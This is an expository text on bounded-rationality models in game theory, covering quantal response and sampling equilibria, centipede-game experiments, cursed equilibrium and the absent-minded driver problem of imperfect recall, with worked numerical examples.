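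Haile and colleagues suggest comparing behaviour across games in which one can reasonably assume that the shocks have the same distribution. If one of two actions gains in expected payoff relative to the other, its share must not fall, whatever that distribution is. With more actions, ranked by how much each gained, the total probability of the top one, the top two and so on must not fall.

This makes the column test much stronger. Before the bonus, 62 per cent of one-trial samplers play a, which pays about 0.53 more than b. After it, only half play a, although a now pays 1 more than b. No single distribution of shocks allows a QRE to match both results. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned a related condition into a statistical test for any number of games. For two games, the condition requires that the change in each action's probability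 times the change in its expected payoff, summed over all actions, is at least zero.

### A general definition that leaves out Nash equilibrium

Osborne and Rubinstein offer a framework that includes most of these models. To a player who knows what share of the population chooses each action, an action is a lottery over payoffs. In the example, a pays 2 with probability p and 4 with probability 1 − p. A choice function takes the lotteries, one per action, and gives the probability that the player picks each action. In a procedural equilibrium for that function, the population shares equal these probabilities.

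The equilibrium is an S(1) equilibrium if the choice function draws once from each lottery and picks the one with the highest draw, and a logit QRE if it applies the logit formula to the lotteries' averages. The definition uses lists because people may react to the order of the options or to an option appearing twice.

Nash equilibrium does not fit, and two small games show why.

| First game | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
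|---|---|---|
| **She plays a** | 1 | 1 |
| **She plays b** | 1 | 0 |

| Second game | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays a** | 0 | 1 |
| **She plays b** | 1 | 1 |

Everybody plays a in the only symmetric Nash equilibrium of the first game, and everybody plays b in that of the second. In both equilibria, a player faces the same list of two lotteries, each paying 1 for certain. A choice function gives the same result for the same list, so it cannot select a in one game and b in the other.

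The player is indifferent in both games. Everybody plays a in the first game only because a would be strictly better if some people played b. In a Nash equilibrium, a player's strategy is both her choice and other people's belief about her, which makes their choices optimal. This second role can determine what she does when she is indifferent.

Harsanyi's private bonuses provide the missing reason. If each player of the first game has a bonus between −*e* and *e* for playing *a*, the share playing *a* is (1 + *e*)/(1 + 2*e*). A few people dislike *a* enough to play *b*, which makes *a* slightly better for everyone else. As *e* shrinks, the share playing *a* approaches 1. For each positive *e*, this outcome is a procedural equilibrium because it follows Rosenthal's rule, but the Nash equilibrium it approaches is not a procedural equilibrium for any single choice function.

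Action sampling does not fit the framework either. A player who observes a few opponents compares all her actions against the same sample, so her choice depends on which payoffs occur together, and a list of separate lotteries does not record this.

### When players both sample and err

Osawa's sampling logit equilibrium combines action sampling with the logit. Each player observes k opponents and applies the logit formula to each action's average payoff against them. In the game with payoffs 2, 4, 3 and 1 and with λ = 1, a player who observes one person plays a with probability 0.27 after seeing a and 0.95 after seeing b. The equilibrium share of a is then about 0.57. It is 0.60 with two observations and approaches the ordinary logit value of 0.62 as k grows.

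Sampling error also favours actions whose estimated payoff varies more. In the earlier game, action T always gives a payoff of 1, while M and B each give 1 against T, 0 against themselves and 2 against each other. In the ordinary logit equilibrium, all three give 1 on average, and each has a share of one third. Suppose instead that each player observes one opponent, again with λ = 1. If she sees T, she estimates that all three actions are equally good and chooses each with probability one third. If she sees M, she estimates payoffs of 1 for T, 0 for M and 2 for B, and chooses T with probability 0.24. If she sees B, the estimates for M and B are swapped, and she again chooses T with probability 0.24. In equilibrium, T's share falls to 27 per cent, and M and B have nearly 37 per cent each.

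T loses because its estimated payoff never varies. The logit formula weights an action by e raised to the power of λ times its payoff, and this function curves upwards. With λ = 1, overestimating a payoff by 1 multiplies the weight by 2.72, and underestimating it by 1 multiplies the weight by 0.37. The average of the two is 1.54, so errors that average to zero in the estimate still raise the action's average weight. Players choose M so often when it looks good that this outweighs the occasions when it looks bad, even though they have no taste for risk.

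For large samples, Osawa approximates the players as fully informed logit players whose payoff from each action includes a premium of λσ²/(2k). σ² is the variance, across observed opponents, of the difference between the action's payoff and the average payoff of all actions. With ten observations and λ = 1, the premium in the three-action game is about 0.03 for M and B and zero for T. The approximation needs k to be large compared with λ², so players with a precision of λ = 10 would have to observe hundreds of people for it to apply.

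When there are only two actions, the premium always favours the worse one. If a player with full information would choose the better action 90 per cent of the time, errors that make it look better can raise that share by at most ten percentage points, while errors that make it look worse can lower it by much more. This is why the share of a in the example moves from 0.62 towards one half when players observe only one or two people.

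Sampling error resembles the private shocks in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), but its size depends on what the population does. There is no error when everyone plays the same action, even with a single observation, and samples vary most when the population is evenly divided. A QRE with one fixed distribution of shocks therefore cannot in general reproduce a sampling logit equilibrium across different games, even if it matches the action shares in one of them.

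## How do limited players handle games with several moves and hidden information?

In chess, bargaining and most sales, people move in turn and see at least some of what has already happened. Theorists draw such a game as a tree, where each point is a position where somebody has to move, each branch is an action, and each end gives the players' payoffs. A strategy is a plan that names an action for every position where the player might have to move.

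A card player doesn't know which hand her opponent holds, so many positions look the same to her. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, and she has to act the same way at all of them. In chess, every information set contains one position. The models below assume that players remember their own earlier moves, because forgetting them raises further problems.

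### Backward induction

Suppose a firm can enter a market or stay out. If it enters, the established firm either starts a price war or shares the customers.

| | Newcomer's payoff | Established firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer stays out** | 1 | 3 |
| **Newcomer enters, price war** | 0 | 0 |
| **Newcomer enters, customers shared** | 2 | 1 |

Backward induction starts with the last move. After entry, the established firm gets 1 from sharing and 0 from a price war, so it shares. The newcomer foresees this and enters, because it gets 2 from entering and 1 from staying out.

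The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the established firm plans a price war and the newcomer stays out. Neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, but only because the established firm never has to carry out its threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, a part of the tree that starts from a single position the players can recognise. When nothing is hidden, backward induction finds these equilibria.

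With hidden information, a player also needs beliefs about which position she is in. In a sequential equilibrium, she does what is best given her beliefs and the other players' strategies, and her beliefs follow from those strategies at every position that play can reach. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, shows that every sequential equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

Players who try each action once also learn to ignore the threat. A newcomer stays out if her trial of entry met a price war, so the share p of newcomers who stay out equals the share of established firms that fight. An established firm fights only if its trial of fighting met a newcomer who stayed out. In that case, it always fights if its trial of sharing met a newcomer who entered, and fights half the time if that trial met one who stayed out. So p = p(1 − p) + p²/2, which means p must be 0. Osborne and Rubinstein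 prove the same result for every game of this shape in which backward induction leads to the last ending.

### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal's centipede game (1981) is the standard example of backward induction going wrong. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass. Each would rather stop now than have the other stop at the next move, but would prefer that both pass. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play it for money, with two pots, one four times as big as the other. Whoever stopped took the big pot and left the other player the small one, and each pass doubled both.

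| | Stop at move 1 | Stop at move 2 | Stop at move 3 | Stop at move 4 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First mover gets** | $0.40 | $0.20 | $1.60 | $0.80 | $6.40 |
| **Second mover gets** | $0.10 | $0.80 | $0.40 | $3.20 | $1.60 |

At move 4 the second mover prefers $3.20 to $1.60 and stops. The first mover therefore stops at move 3, preferring $1.60 to the $0.80 she would get at move 4. At move 2 the second mover then prefers $0.80 to $0.40 and stops, so the first mover stops at once for $0.40. Stopping at once is also the only Nash equilibrium outcome.

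The experiment had 138 participants, and nobody met the same opponent twice. McKelvey and Palfrey's 2015 erratum to a later paper gives the number of games that reached each move. Of 281 four-move games, only 20 ended at the first move, 100 at the second, 104 at the third and 43 at the fourth. In the other 14, nobody stopped. First movers earned about $1.13 per game on average and second movers about $1.01, far more than the $0.40 and $0.10 they would have earned in equilibrium.

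In the six-move version, 2 of 281 games ended on the first move. According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, the share rose to 15 per cent in a session with higher payoffs. Games also got shorter as participants gained experience. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster than in the original experiment.

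McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the passing by altruism. If a few players always pass because they care about the other person's earnings, a selfish player who might be facing one of them also has a reason to pass. That reason is stronger if passing makes her opponent think she is an altruist. Selfish players then pass early and become more likely to stop as the pots grow.

A second experiment cast doubt on altruism as the explanation. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) describes a game that starts with two equal pots, after which each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. The total never grows, so an altruist gains nothing by passing, and stopping at the first move splits the money equally. More than half of the games still went past the first move, although all of them ended early. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede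 games* (1996) concludes that altruism cannot account for these results. Altruism probably still matters when the pots grow. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) reports much more passing in such games than in games with a constant total, and Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016), who reviewed the experiments, consider concern for others the strongest explanation of cooperation.

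### Errors at every move

McKelvey and Palfrey's other explanation was that people make mistakes and know that others do too. In an agent quantal response equilibrium, each player behaves as if a separate agent with her payoffs chose at each of her information sets. The agents err independently, and each knows how often later agents will err. The logit version uses the ordinary logit formula at each information set, with precision λ.

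The four-move game shows how late errors affect early moves. The best-fitting λ is 1.70 when payoffs are in dollars.

1. At move 4, stopping pays $1.60 more than passing. The second mover stops with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.70 × 1.60)), or 94 per cent.
2. At move 3, passing therefore leads to $0.80 with probability 0.94 and to $6.40 with probability 0.06, an average of about $1.15. Stopping pays $1.60, so the first mover stops 68 per cent of the time.
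3. At move 2, passing is worth about $1.26 on average and stopping $0.80. The second mover stops only 32 per cent of the time.
4. At move 1, passing is worth $1.06 and stopping $0.40, so the first mover stops 25 per cent of the time.

Passing is the better choice at the first two moves because the first mover passes by mistake at move 3 about a third of the time. If she always stopped there, the second mover would get only $0.40 by passing at move 2, compared with $0.80 by stopping.

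*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* offers this as an explanation for behaviour that researchers had attributed to altruism. However, first movers in the four-move game stopped at once only 7 per cent of the time, less often than the model predicts. The gap is wider in the six-move game, where the model predicts 24 per cent and fewer than 1 per cent did so. The best-fitting λ also falls from 1.70 in the four-move game to 0.61 in the six-move game, so no single precision fits both. The fit improves considerably if 3 or 4 per cent of players are assumed to be altruists. The model then predicts that 8.5 per cent stop at once in the four-move game and 3 per cent in the six-move game.

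Because errors occur at each information set, the way a choice is divided into steps matters. Someone who picks at once from three options that pay the same chooses each a third of the time. If she first decides whether to take option A, and only then picks between B and C, she takes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Standard theory treats these two game trees as equivalent. In experiments by Andrew Schotter and colleagues, people behaved differently across such trees, in ways consistent with the model.

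### Trying each plan once

Osborne and Rubinstein apply their sampling procedure to game trees by letting each player try every plan once. In their shortest centipede game, the first mover can stop, for payoffs of 1 to her and 0 to the second mover. If she passes, the second mover can stop, for payoffs of 0 and 3, or pass, for 2 and 2. The first mover chooses to stop only if the second mover stopped when she tried passing, so both players stop with the same probability p. The second mover chooses to stop if her trial of stopping met a first mover who passed, and does so half the time if the first mover stopped in both of her trials. So p = 1 − p + p²/2, which gives p = 2 − √2, or about 59 per cent.

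As the game gets longer, the probability that the first mover stops at once approaches zero. Let each player have T opportunities to stop, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second mover stop at their first opportunity. Stopping at once gives the first mover her best result only if the second mover stopped at his first opportunity in the trials of all T of her other plans, so p = qᵀ. The second mover can choose to stop at his first opportunity only if the first mover passed when he tried that plan, or if all his T + 1 trials ended at the first move and tied. So q is at most 1 − p + pᵀ⁺¹/(T + 1). If p stayed well above zero as T grew, q would stay well below 1, and p = qᵀ would shrink to zero, a contradiction. These conditions limit p to at most 28 per cent when T is 4, 16 per cent when it is 10 and about 3 per cent when it is 100.

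The proof depends on breaking ties evenly. In *Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) break every tie in favour of the plan that stops earliest. Everyone stopping at once is then an equilibrium, but it is unstable in games with at least three moves. Suppose that in a four-move game nearly everyone stops at once, but in each role a small share ε stops at the second opportunity and another share ε never stops. When a second mover tries never stopping, she meets a first mover who passes with probability 2ε. When she tries her other plans, she almost certainly meets first movers who stop at once. About 2ε of the new second movers therefore choose never to stop, which is twice the current share, so passing spreads.

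For games of three to six moves, Sandholm and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium besides immediate stopping, and that it is locally stable. In games of any length, more than 96 per cent of matches in any such equilibrium end at one of the last five possible endings. Immediate stopping, the standard prediction, remains unstable as long as players try each plan fewer times than the game has moves. In numerical work on the four-move game, the population cycled when the number of trials was large, and players still passed a good deal even with 200 trials of each plan.

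With one trial per strategy, only the order of the payoffs matters, and McKelvey and Palfrey's dollar amounts have the same order as the payoffs in Sandholm and colleagues' model. The stable equilibrium Sandholm and colleagues find therefore gives a prediction for the experiment without fitting any parameters.

| Four-move games that end at (%) | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Nobody stops |
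|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 36 | 37 | 15 | 5 |
| Agent QRE, λ = 1.70 | 25 | 24 | 35 | 15 | 1 |
| One trial of each plan | 11 | 30 | 33 | 16 | 9 |

McKelvey and Palfrey measure fit by the log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model gives higher probabilities to what people did. The log-likelihood is −390 for sampling, −425 for agent QRE and −403 for agent QRE with altruists. In the six-move game, sampling (−537) fits about as well as agent QRE (−534) and much worse than the version with altruists (−454), mainly because samplers almost never stop at the first two moves, whereas 20 of the 281 games ended there.

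This is a surprisingly good result for a procedure that the participants did not use. They saw all the payoffs and played about ten games each without trying every plan in turn.

Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that the procedure makes sense here. In their shortest centipede, the second mover may decide that passing is better because she tried passing against somebody who passed and stopping against somebody who had already stopped. But the second trial ended before she could move, so she learned nothing from it about stopping. If she compared only trials in which she got to move, she would find that stopping gives her 3 and passing gives her 2. They conclude that the procedure suits the centipede game only if both players fail to understand the structure of the tree. It might suit a newcomer who knows her plans only as routines to follow, but hardly someone looking at a diagram of the game.

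### Missing what an action reveals

Both players see everything in the centipede game. In other games, one player knows something the other doesn't, and her action may reveal it. People often overlook this. In an auction for an object that is worth the same unknown amount to every bidder, the winner usually has the most favorable information about its value. Bidders who overlook this pay too much, a mistake economists call the winner's curse.

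*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) gives a general model of Bayesian games in which players know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. Each player believes that with probability χ the others take each action at its average frequency, regardless of their information, and that otherwise they follow their actual strategies. The result is a Bayesian equilibrium when χ is 0, while at χ = 1 players are "fully cursed" and infer nothing about others' private information from their actions.

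For example, a buyer makes one offer for a company. The company is worth v to its owner, who knows v, and 1.5v to the buyer, who knows only that v is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The owner accepts any offer above v.

A rational buyer realises that an offer of b succeeds only when v, the company's value to its owner, is below b. The companies she gets are worth b/2 to their owners on average and 0.75b to her, so she loses an average of a quarter of her bid on each purchase. Her best offer is 0, even though the company is always worth more to her than to its owner.

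A fully cursed buyer knows that an offer of b succeeds with probability b/100 but thinks acceptance is unrelated to v. She expects the company to be worth 1.5 × 50 = 75 to her and maximises (b/100)(75 − b), which gives an offer of 37.5. When an owner accepts, the company is worth about 28 to her on average, so she loses about 9. For other values of χ, the offer is 150χ/(1 + 3χ), or 30 when χ is 0.5.

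If the company were worth three times as much to the buyer as to its owner, the same mistake would make her offer too little. A rational buyer would offer 100, but a fully cursed one would offer 75, because she doesn't see that a higher offer also attracts more valuable companies.

In an experiment by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman with the factor of 1.5, most offers were between 50 and 75, well above the 37.5 that a fully cursed buyer would offer. When Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll let people play 20 times and see their profit after each round, the average offer fell only from 57 to 55. Cursedness predicts the direction of the error, but something else must push offers higher. Perhaps buyers look for a price between the owner's average value of 50 and their own of 75. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) replaces the owner with a fixed rule, so the buyer has no opponent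 to misread. People still overbid, which suggests that they have trouble reasoning about events that have not yet happened, whether or not another person is involved.

In the experiments Eyster and Rabin analyse, every χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than the rational value of 0, except in one condition of a jury experiment. They also point out the implausible prediction that a cursed buyer would make an offer even if the company were worth less to the buyer than to its owner and both knew it.

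Cursed equilibrium has trouble with games in which players see one another move. A fully cursed buyer would ignore the information in an offer she has just received, as well as what she could learn from a hypothetical acceptance. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to game trees by assuming that players draw conclusions from events they have observed but neglect what they could learn from hypothetical ones. Suppose the owner can put the company up for sale at 60. A buyer who sees it for sale infers that v is below 60, expects the company to be worth 45 to her, and declines. If she has to commit in advance to buying whenever the owner is willing to sell, she may expect it to be worth 75 and agree.

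### Treating different moves as the same

In Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium (2005), players group several of an opponent's decisions into one class. They know the opponent's average behaviour within the class and expect that average at every decision in it.

Suppose that the first mover in the four-move centipede bundles the second mover's two decisions. The second mover always passes at move 2 and stops at move 4, so she passes half the time on average, and the first mover expects a 50 per cent chance of a pass at move 4. At move 3, passing seems to the first mover to be worth ($6.40 + $0.80)/2 = $3.60, against $1.60 for stopping, so she passes, and she passes at move 1 as well. The second mover correctly expects this and waits until move 4 to collect $3.20. Both players do what seems best to them, and the first mover's expectation is right on average.

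If she treated the two decisions separately, she would know that the second mover stops at move 4, and the passing would unravel. The prediction depends on how players group decisions, and the modeller has to choose that grouping. Eyster and Rabin consider this reasonable to ask of a modeller, though it makes the theory harder to apply uniformly. Jehiel and Frédéric Koessler later extended the theory to games with hidden information by letting players group together opponents who know different things. One such grouping gives the fully cursed equilibrium.

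### Looking only a few moves ahead

Backward induction also requires a player to think through the whole tree. Early in the twentieth century, Ernst Zermelo proved a result which implies that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which is true, because the calculation is far too long. Rubinstein observed that players instead check a few likely lines and judge the position at the end of each, for example by counting pieces. He knew of no satisfactory analytical model of this behaviour, and illustrated the difficulty with two attempts.

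In both models, a player collects a payoff at every move and cares only about the total over the next few moves. She knows how the other players will respond. In one model she takes her own later moves within that window as given, as if somebody else were going to make them, while in the other she plans them freely.

Rubinstein's giving game distinguishes between the two. Two players take turns choosing whether to give or refuse. When a player gives, she loses 2 and the other gains 3. When she refuses, both get 0. After each move, the game has a small chance of ending. Each player looks three moves ahead, counting her current move, the other player's reply and her next move. Suppose both players give until somebody refuses, and then refuse forever.

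- A player who plans freely intends to give now, receive, and then refuse. She expects −2 + 3 + 0 = 1. Refusing now would bring her 0, because the other person would refuse as well, so she gives.
- A player who takes her next move as given knows that she will give again. She expects −2 + 3 − 2 = −1 and refuses at once.

Mutual giving is an equilibrium only if players plan freely. But each time a player reaches the move at which she expected to refuse, she has a new window of three moves and gives again, so her prediction that she will refuse is always wrong.

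A player who takes her own later moves as given can choose badly even when nobody else is playing. Suppose a person can accept or refuse a payment in each period, the payment doubles each period, and she looks two periods ahead. Although she loses nothing by accepting, refusing every other payment is an equilibrium. She refuses a payment of 1 because she expects to accept the next payment, 2, if she refuses this one, and to refuse it if she accepts this one. In the model where she can plan her later moves freely, she accepts every payment.

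Rubinstein thought both models failed to capture the spirit of limited foresight. In one, the player takes her own later moves as given, ignoring that she can influence them. In the other, she plans freely and is assumed to know what everybody else will do, but not what she will do herself.

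## What if a player forgets what she has already done?

The players in the previous section might misread a game or look only a few moves ahead, but they all remembered their own moves. Harold Kuhn defined this property, called perfect recall, in 1953. A player's experience at a position is the ordered list of the information sets she has been at and the actions she took there. A game has perfect recall if all positions in the same information set come with the same experience. Otherwise it has imperfect recall, because a player who cannot distinguish positions with different experiences has lost something she once knew.

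Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, study games with a single player and give examples of three ways to forget:

- She forgets what she did. For example, she chooses a password, L or R, and later has to repeat it. Repeating L pays 1, repeating R pays 2 and a mismatch pays 0.
- She forgets what she learned. Chance picks left or right, and she sees which. She can stop and collect 2, or go on and name the side later, when she no longer knows it. Suppose that a correct answer pays 3 for left and 4 for right, and a wrong one pays 0.
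- She forgets that she has moved at all, so one information set contains two positions on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness.

A player can have imperfect recall without a failing memory. A driver may picture every exit perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth. The player may also be an organisation whose agents share a goal but cannot pass on everything they know.

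### The absent-minded driver

Late at night, a driver sits in a bar and plans her trip home. To get home, she has to leave the highway at the second exit, which gives her a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and a payoff of 0. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

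She gets 0 if she always exits and 1 if she always continues. No fixed rule takes her home, because she would have to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, and she cannot tell them apart. But she can choose at random at each junction. If she continues with probability p, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². Her average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. At that value, her average payoff is 4/3 and she gets home on two trips in nine.

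John Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the player is absent-minded. Without absentmindedness, each information set comes up at most once on any path, so her average payoff is linear in the probability of each action there. A linear function always reaches its maximum at an endpoint, so some fixed action does at least as well as randomising. The absent-minded driver uses the same probability p twice on the way to the motel, so the payoff is a curve that peaks between 0 and 1.

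### Randomising before the game or during it

The driver's plan is a behavioural strategy, meaning that she randomises afresh each time she reaches an information set. With a mixed strategy, she would draw one complete plan at random before the game starts. If she tosses a single coin in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing, her average payoff is 0.5 and she never gets home. Kuhn showed that with perfect recall the two kinds of strategy can produce the same chances of each outcome, but the driver's behavioural strategy has no mixed equivalent.

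In the password example, by contrast, randomising beforehand works better than randomising at each step. A player who first draws "L twice" or "R twice" with equal probability always types the same password both times. If she randomises separately at each step, the two sometimes differ. As Rubinstein points out, this mixed strategy assumes that she remembers the result of the draw, even though she cannot remember which password she typed.

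This makes no difference to a lone player who wants the highest average payoff, because some fixed plan is always as good as any mixed one. It matters when an opponent tries to guess what she will do. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forgetful penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice. Suppose she scores only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

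This game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. If the goalkeeper favours one side, she should always shoot to the other, and then he should dive there. If he dives each way half the time, her best plans are to always choose left or to always choose right, because randomising risks a mismatch. He should then dive to the side she always picks. If she could draw one of these two plans beforehand and remember it, she would score half the time in equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues exclude such strategies because they require memory that the player is supposed to lack.

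### Second thoughts at the junction

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and has decided always to continue. When she reaches a junction, she reasons that it is equally likely to be either one, because she passes both on every trip. Exiting would then give her a payoff of 0 or 4, an average of 2, while continuing gives her 1. She wants to change her plan although she has learned nothing, since she already knew in the bar that she would reach a junction. But if her plan is to exit, she can only be at the first junction, and then she should continue.

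The conflict remains if she can randomise. With p = 2/3, she reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so a junction she finds herself at is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. If she now chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, she expects

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

At a junction, the driver's expected payoff is 1.6 if she continues with the planned probability of 2/3, and it rises to 1.8 if she lowers that probability to 1/3. But a driver who used 1/3 at both junctions would average only 1. The only plan she would not want to change on reaching a junction is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

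Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. The driver can decide only what to do at the junction where she is, so she should take her behaviour at the other junction as given, while recognising that she will reason the same way at both. If she expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, because it pays 4 only if she is at the second junction, which has probability 0.4. Continuing pays 1 at the second junction. At the first, it pays 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and she has no reason to abandon her plan.

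If she continues with probability q at the other junction, her expected payoff from continuing at this one exceeds her payoff from exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The numerator is the slope of 4q − 3q², her expected payoff calculated at the bar, so the two calculations agree on whether to raise or lower q. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan passes this test in every one-player game.

In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) still deny that this test is the only correct way to reason. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when she will soon face an identical situation. They also think the paradox is strongest for a driver who cannot randomize. Both of her plans then fail the test, because a driver who always exits would gain by continuing once, and one who always continues would gain by exiting.

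The test also accepts bad plans. If a player expects to type L one time, she should type L the other time, so L twice passes even though R twice pays double. Rubinstein calls this ridiculous in cases where the player can control her later actions. Aumann and colleagues answer that an absent-minded person can coordinate her choices only before she sets out. On that view, she can use the test to confirm a good plan but not to find one. A LessWrong post, *the absent minded driver*, asks why the driver needs a test when she could recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the best plan is the right rule of behaviour, but doubt that a driver who reconsiders at the junction must arrive at it.

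In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argues that one should never put two positions on the same path into one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be called on first. In one equilibrium, both continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that in another equilibrium one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2, which the original driver could not achieve.

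### Where does the driver think she is?

The figure of 0.6 comes from counting junctions. Over many trips, 60 per cent of the junctions she reaches are first ones. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider it reasonable to count trips. Each trip keeps the probability it had in the bar, and the probability of a trip that reaches both junctions is split equally between them. The probability of being at the first junction is then 1/3 + (2/3)/2, or 2/3.

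They show that someone who judges the odds by counting trips can lose money. Suppose a coin toss sends a driver down a road with one junction or a road with two. All three junctions look alike, and she always continues. At each junction, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 on the short road and costs $1 on the long one. Because she counts trips, she thinks the roads are equally likely and accepts every time. She wins $1.10 on half of her trips and loses $2 on the other half, because she takes the bet twice on the long road.

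In Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a car leaves the highway at each of two junctions with probability 1/2, and the passenger cannot tell the junctions apart. At the start, the chance that the car passes both is 1/4. At a junction, she puts it at 1/3 by counting junctions, although she always knew she would reach one. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad buy at the start but a good one at a junction, and a passenger who buys one at every junction gains $5 per trip on average. Aumann and colleagues explain that at the start she knows exactly where she is, while at a junction she may already be at the second one, where the ticket is worth more.

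*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on work showing that each belief rule needs its own assumption about what the driver controls. For different combinations of rule and assumption, the table gives the chance of continuing that she would stick to and the average payoff calculated at the bar.

| Her assumption about the other junction | How she forms beliefs | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
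|---|---|---|---|
| She follows her plan there | Counts junctions | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| She follows her plan there | Counts trips | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| She makes the same new choice there | Counts junctions, using her old plan | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| She makes the same new choice there | Counts junctions, using her new plan | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| She makes the same new choice there | Counts trips, using her new plan | 0.67 | 1.33 |

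The first and last rows both support the best plan. In the last row, she asks how the whole trip will end. Every trip passes a junction, so she learns nothing about the ending by reaching one, and her calculation is the same as in the bar. The fourth row goes wrong because it counts a trip twice if it passes both junctions, although the trip pays only once. The driver who lost money on the bets mixed the rules in another way, by counting trips but treating each bet as separate. If she had recognised that accepting one bet meant accepting them all, she would have seen a loss of $2 on the long road and declined.

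This does not settle which pair of assumptions is right, but the driver's decision no longer depends on the answer. Her beliefs are still disputed. Milano and Perea see a problem in how she should update them on seeing an exit, and propose that she first consider how absent-minded she might be.

### Automata as forgetful players

Second thoughts can also arise without absentmindedness. In the example where chance picks a side, the best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and answer "right", which averages 3. But once the player sees left, she would rather go on and answer "left", for 3 instead of 2. She can do this only if she will remember her new decision after forgetting that she saw left. Piccione and Rubinstein compare her to an officer who sees the battlefield and can tell the artillery whether to fire, but cannot describe the enemy's position.

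A finite automaton stores information in the same way, because its state determines what it does next but does not record how it got there. If it cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, a first defection in round 3 leads to the same state as one in round 30. Afterwards it cannot tell the two histories apart, so they lie in the same information set of the game tree. Since the player's experiences in the two histories differ, it has imperfect recall.

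A player with few states is usually absent-minded. If a game has more periods than her automaton has states, the automaton must be in the same state at two or more points in a single play, and she cannot tell those points apart. The driver is an automaton with one state. With a second state, she could continue in the first and exit in the second, and earn 4 every time instead of 4/3 on average.

The two models still differ because the driver's information sets are given, whereas someone who designs an automaton chooses which histories to group together, and each extra state may lower her payoff. She also chooses the whole machine in advance. If she cannot alter it during play, she is like the driver planning in the bar, except that she cannot reconsider later.

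### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Computer scientists have practical reasons to study forgetting. Poker programs that forget unimportant details of earlier play have room to represent the current situation in more detail, and this technique helped produce the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em. Privacy rules may also require a program to discard information about a person.

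With perfect recall, a computer can find a single player's best plan in time that grows only as a power of the game's size. With imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, so almost certainly no method is fast in every case. It is NP-hard even for games with a single information set and at most three moves on any path. Approximating the best payoff arbitrarily closely is probably infeasible too.

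The difficulty comes from payoff curves like the driver's. A player's average payoff is always a polynomial in her probabilities, and Tewolde and colleagues show how to construct a game with any given polynomial as its average payoff. So finding the best plan is as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over the possible probabilities. The problem is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, because a player who only forgets her earlier actions is like a team whose members cannot talk to one another, and finding the best combination of their actions is NP-hard.

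Plans that pass the test of changing one decision at a time are easier to find. At these plans, no small change in the probabilities raises the payoff to first order, as at the driver's 2/3. A computer can search for one by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities to raise the payoff. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note that this takes a reasonable time if moderate accuracy is enough. Very high accuracy probably still takes too long.

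Such a plan can be very poor. Suppose that home is at the third exit and pays 6, and every other outcome pays 0. Always exiting passes the test, because a driver who continues once leaves at the second exit and still gets 0. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction, which pays 8/9 on average. A driver who assumes that she will make the same choice at every junction would not always exit, but in general the plans that satisfy her are harder to compute.

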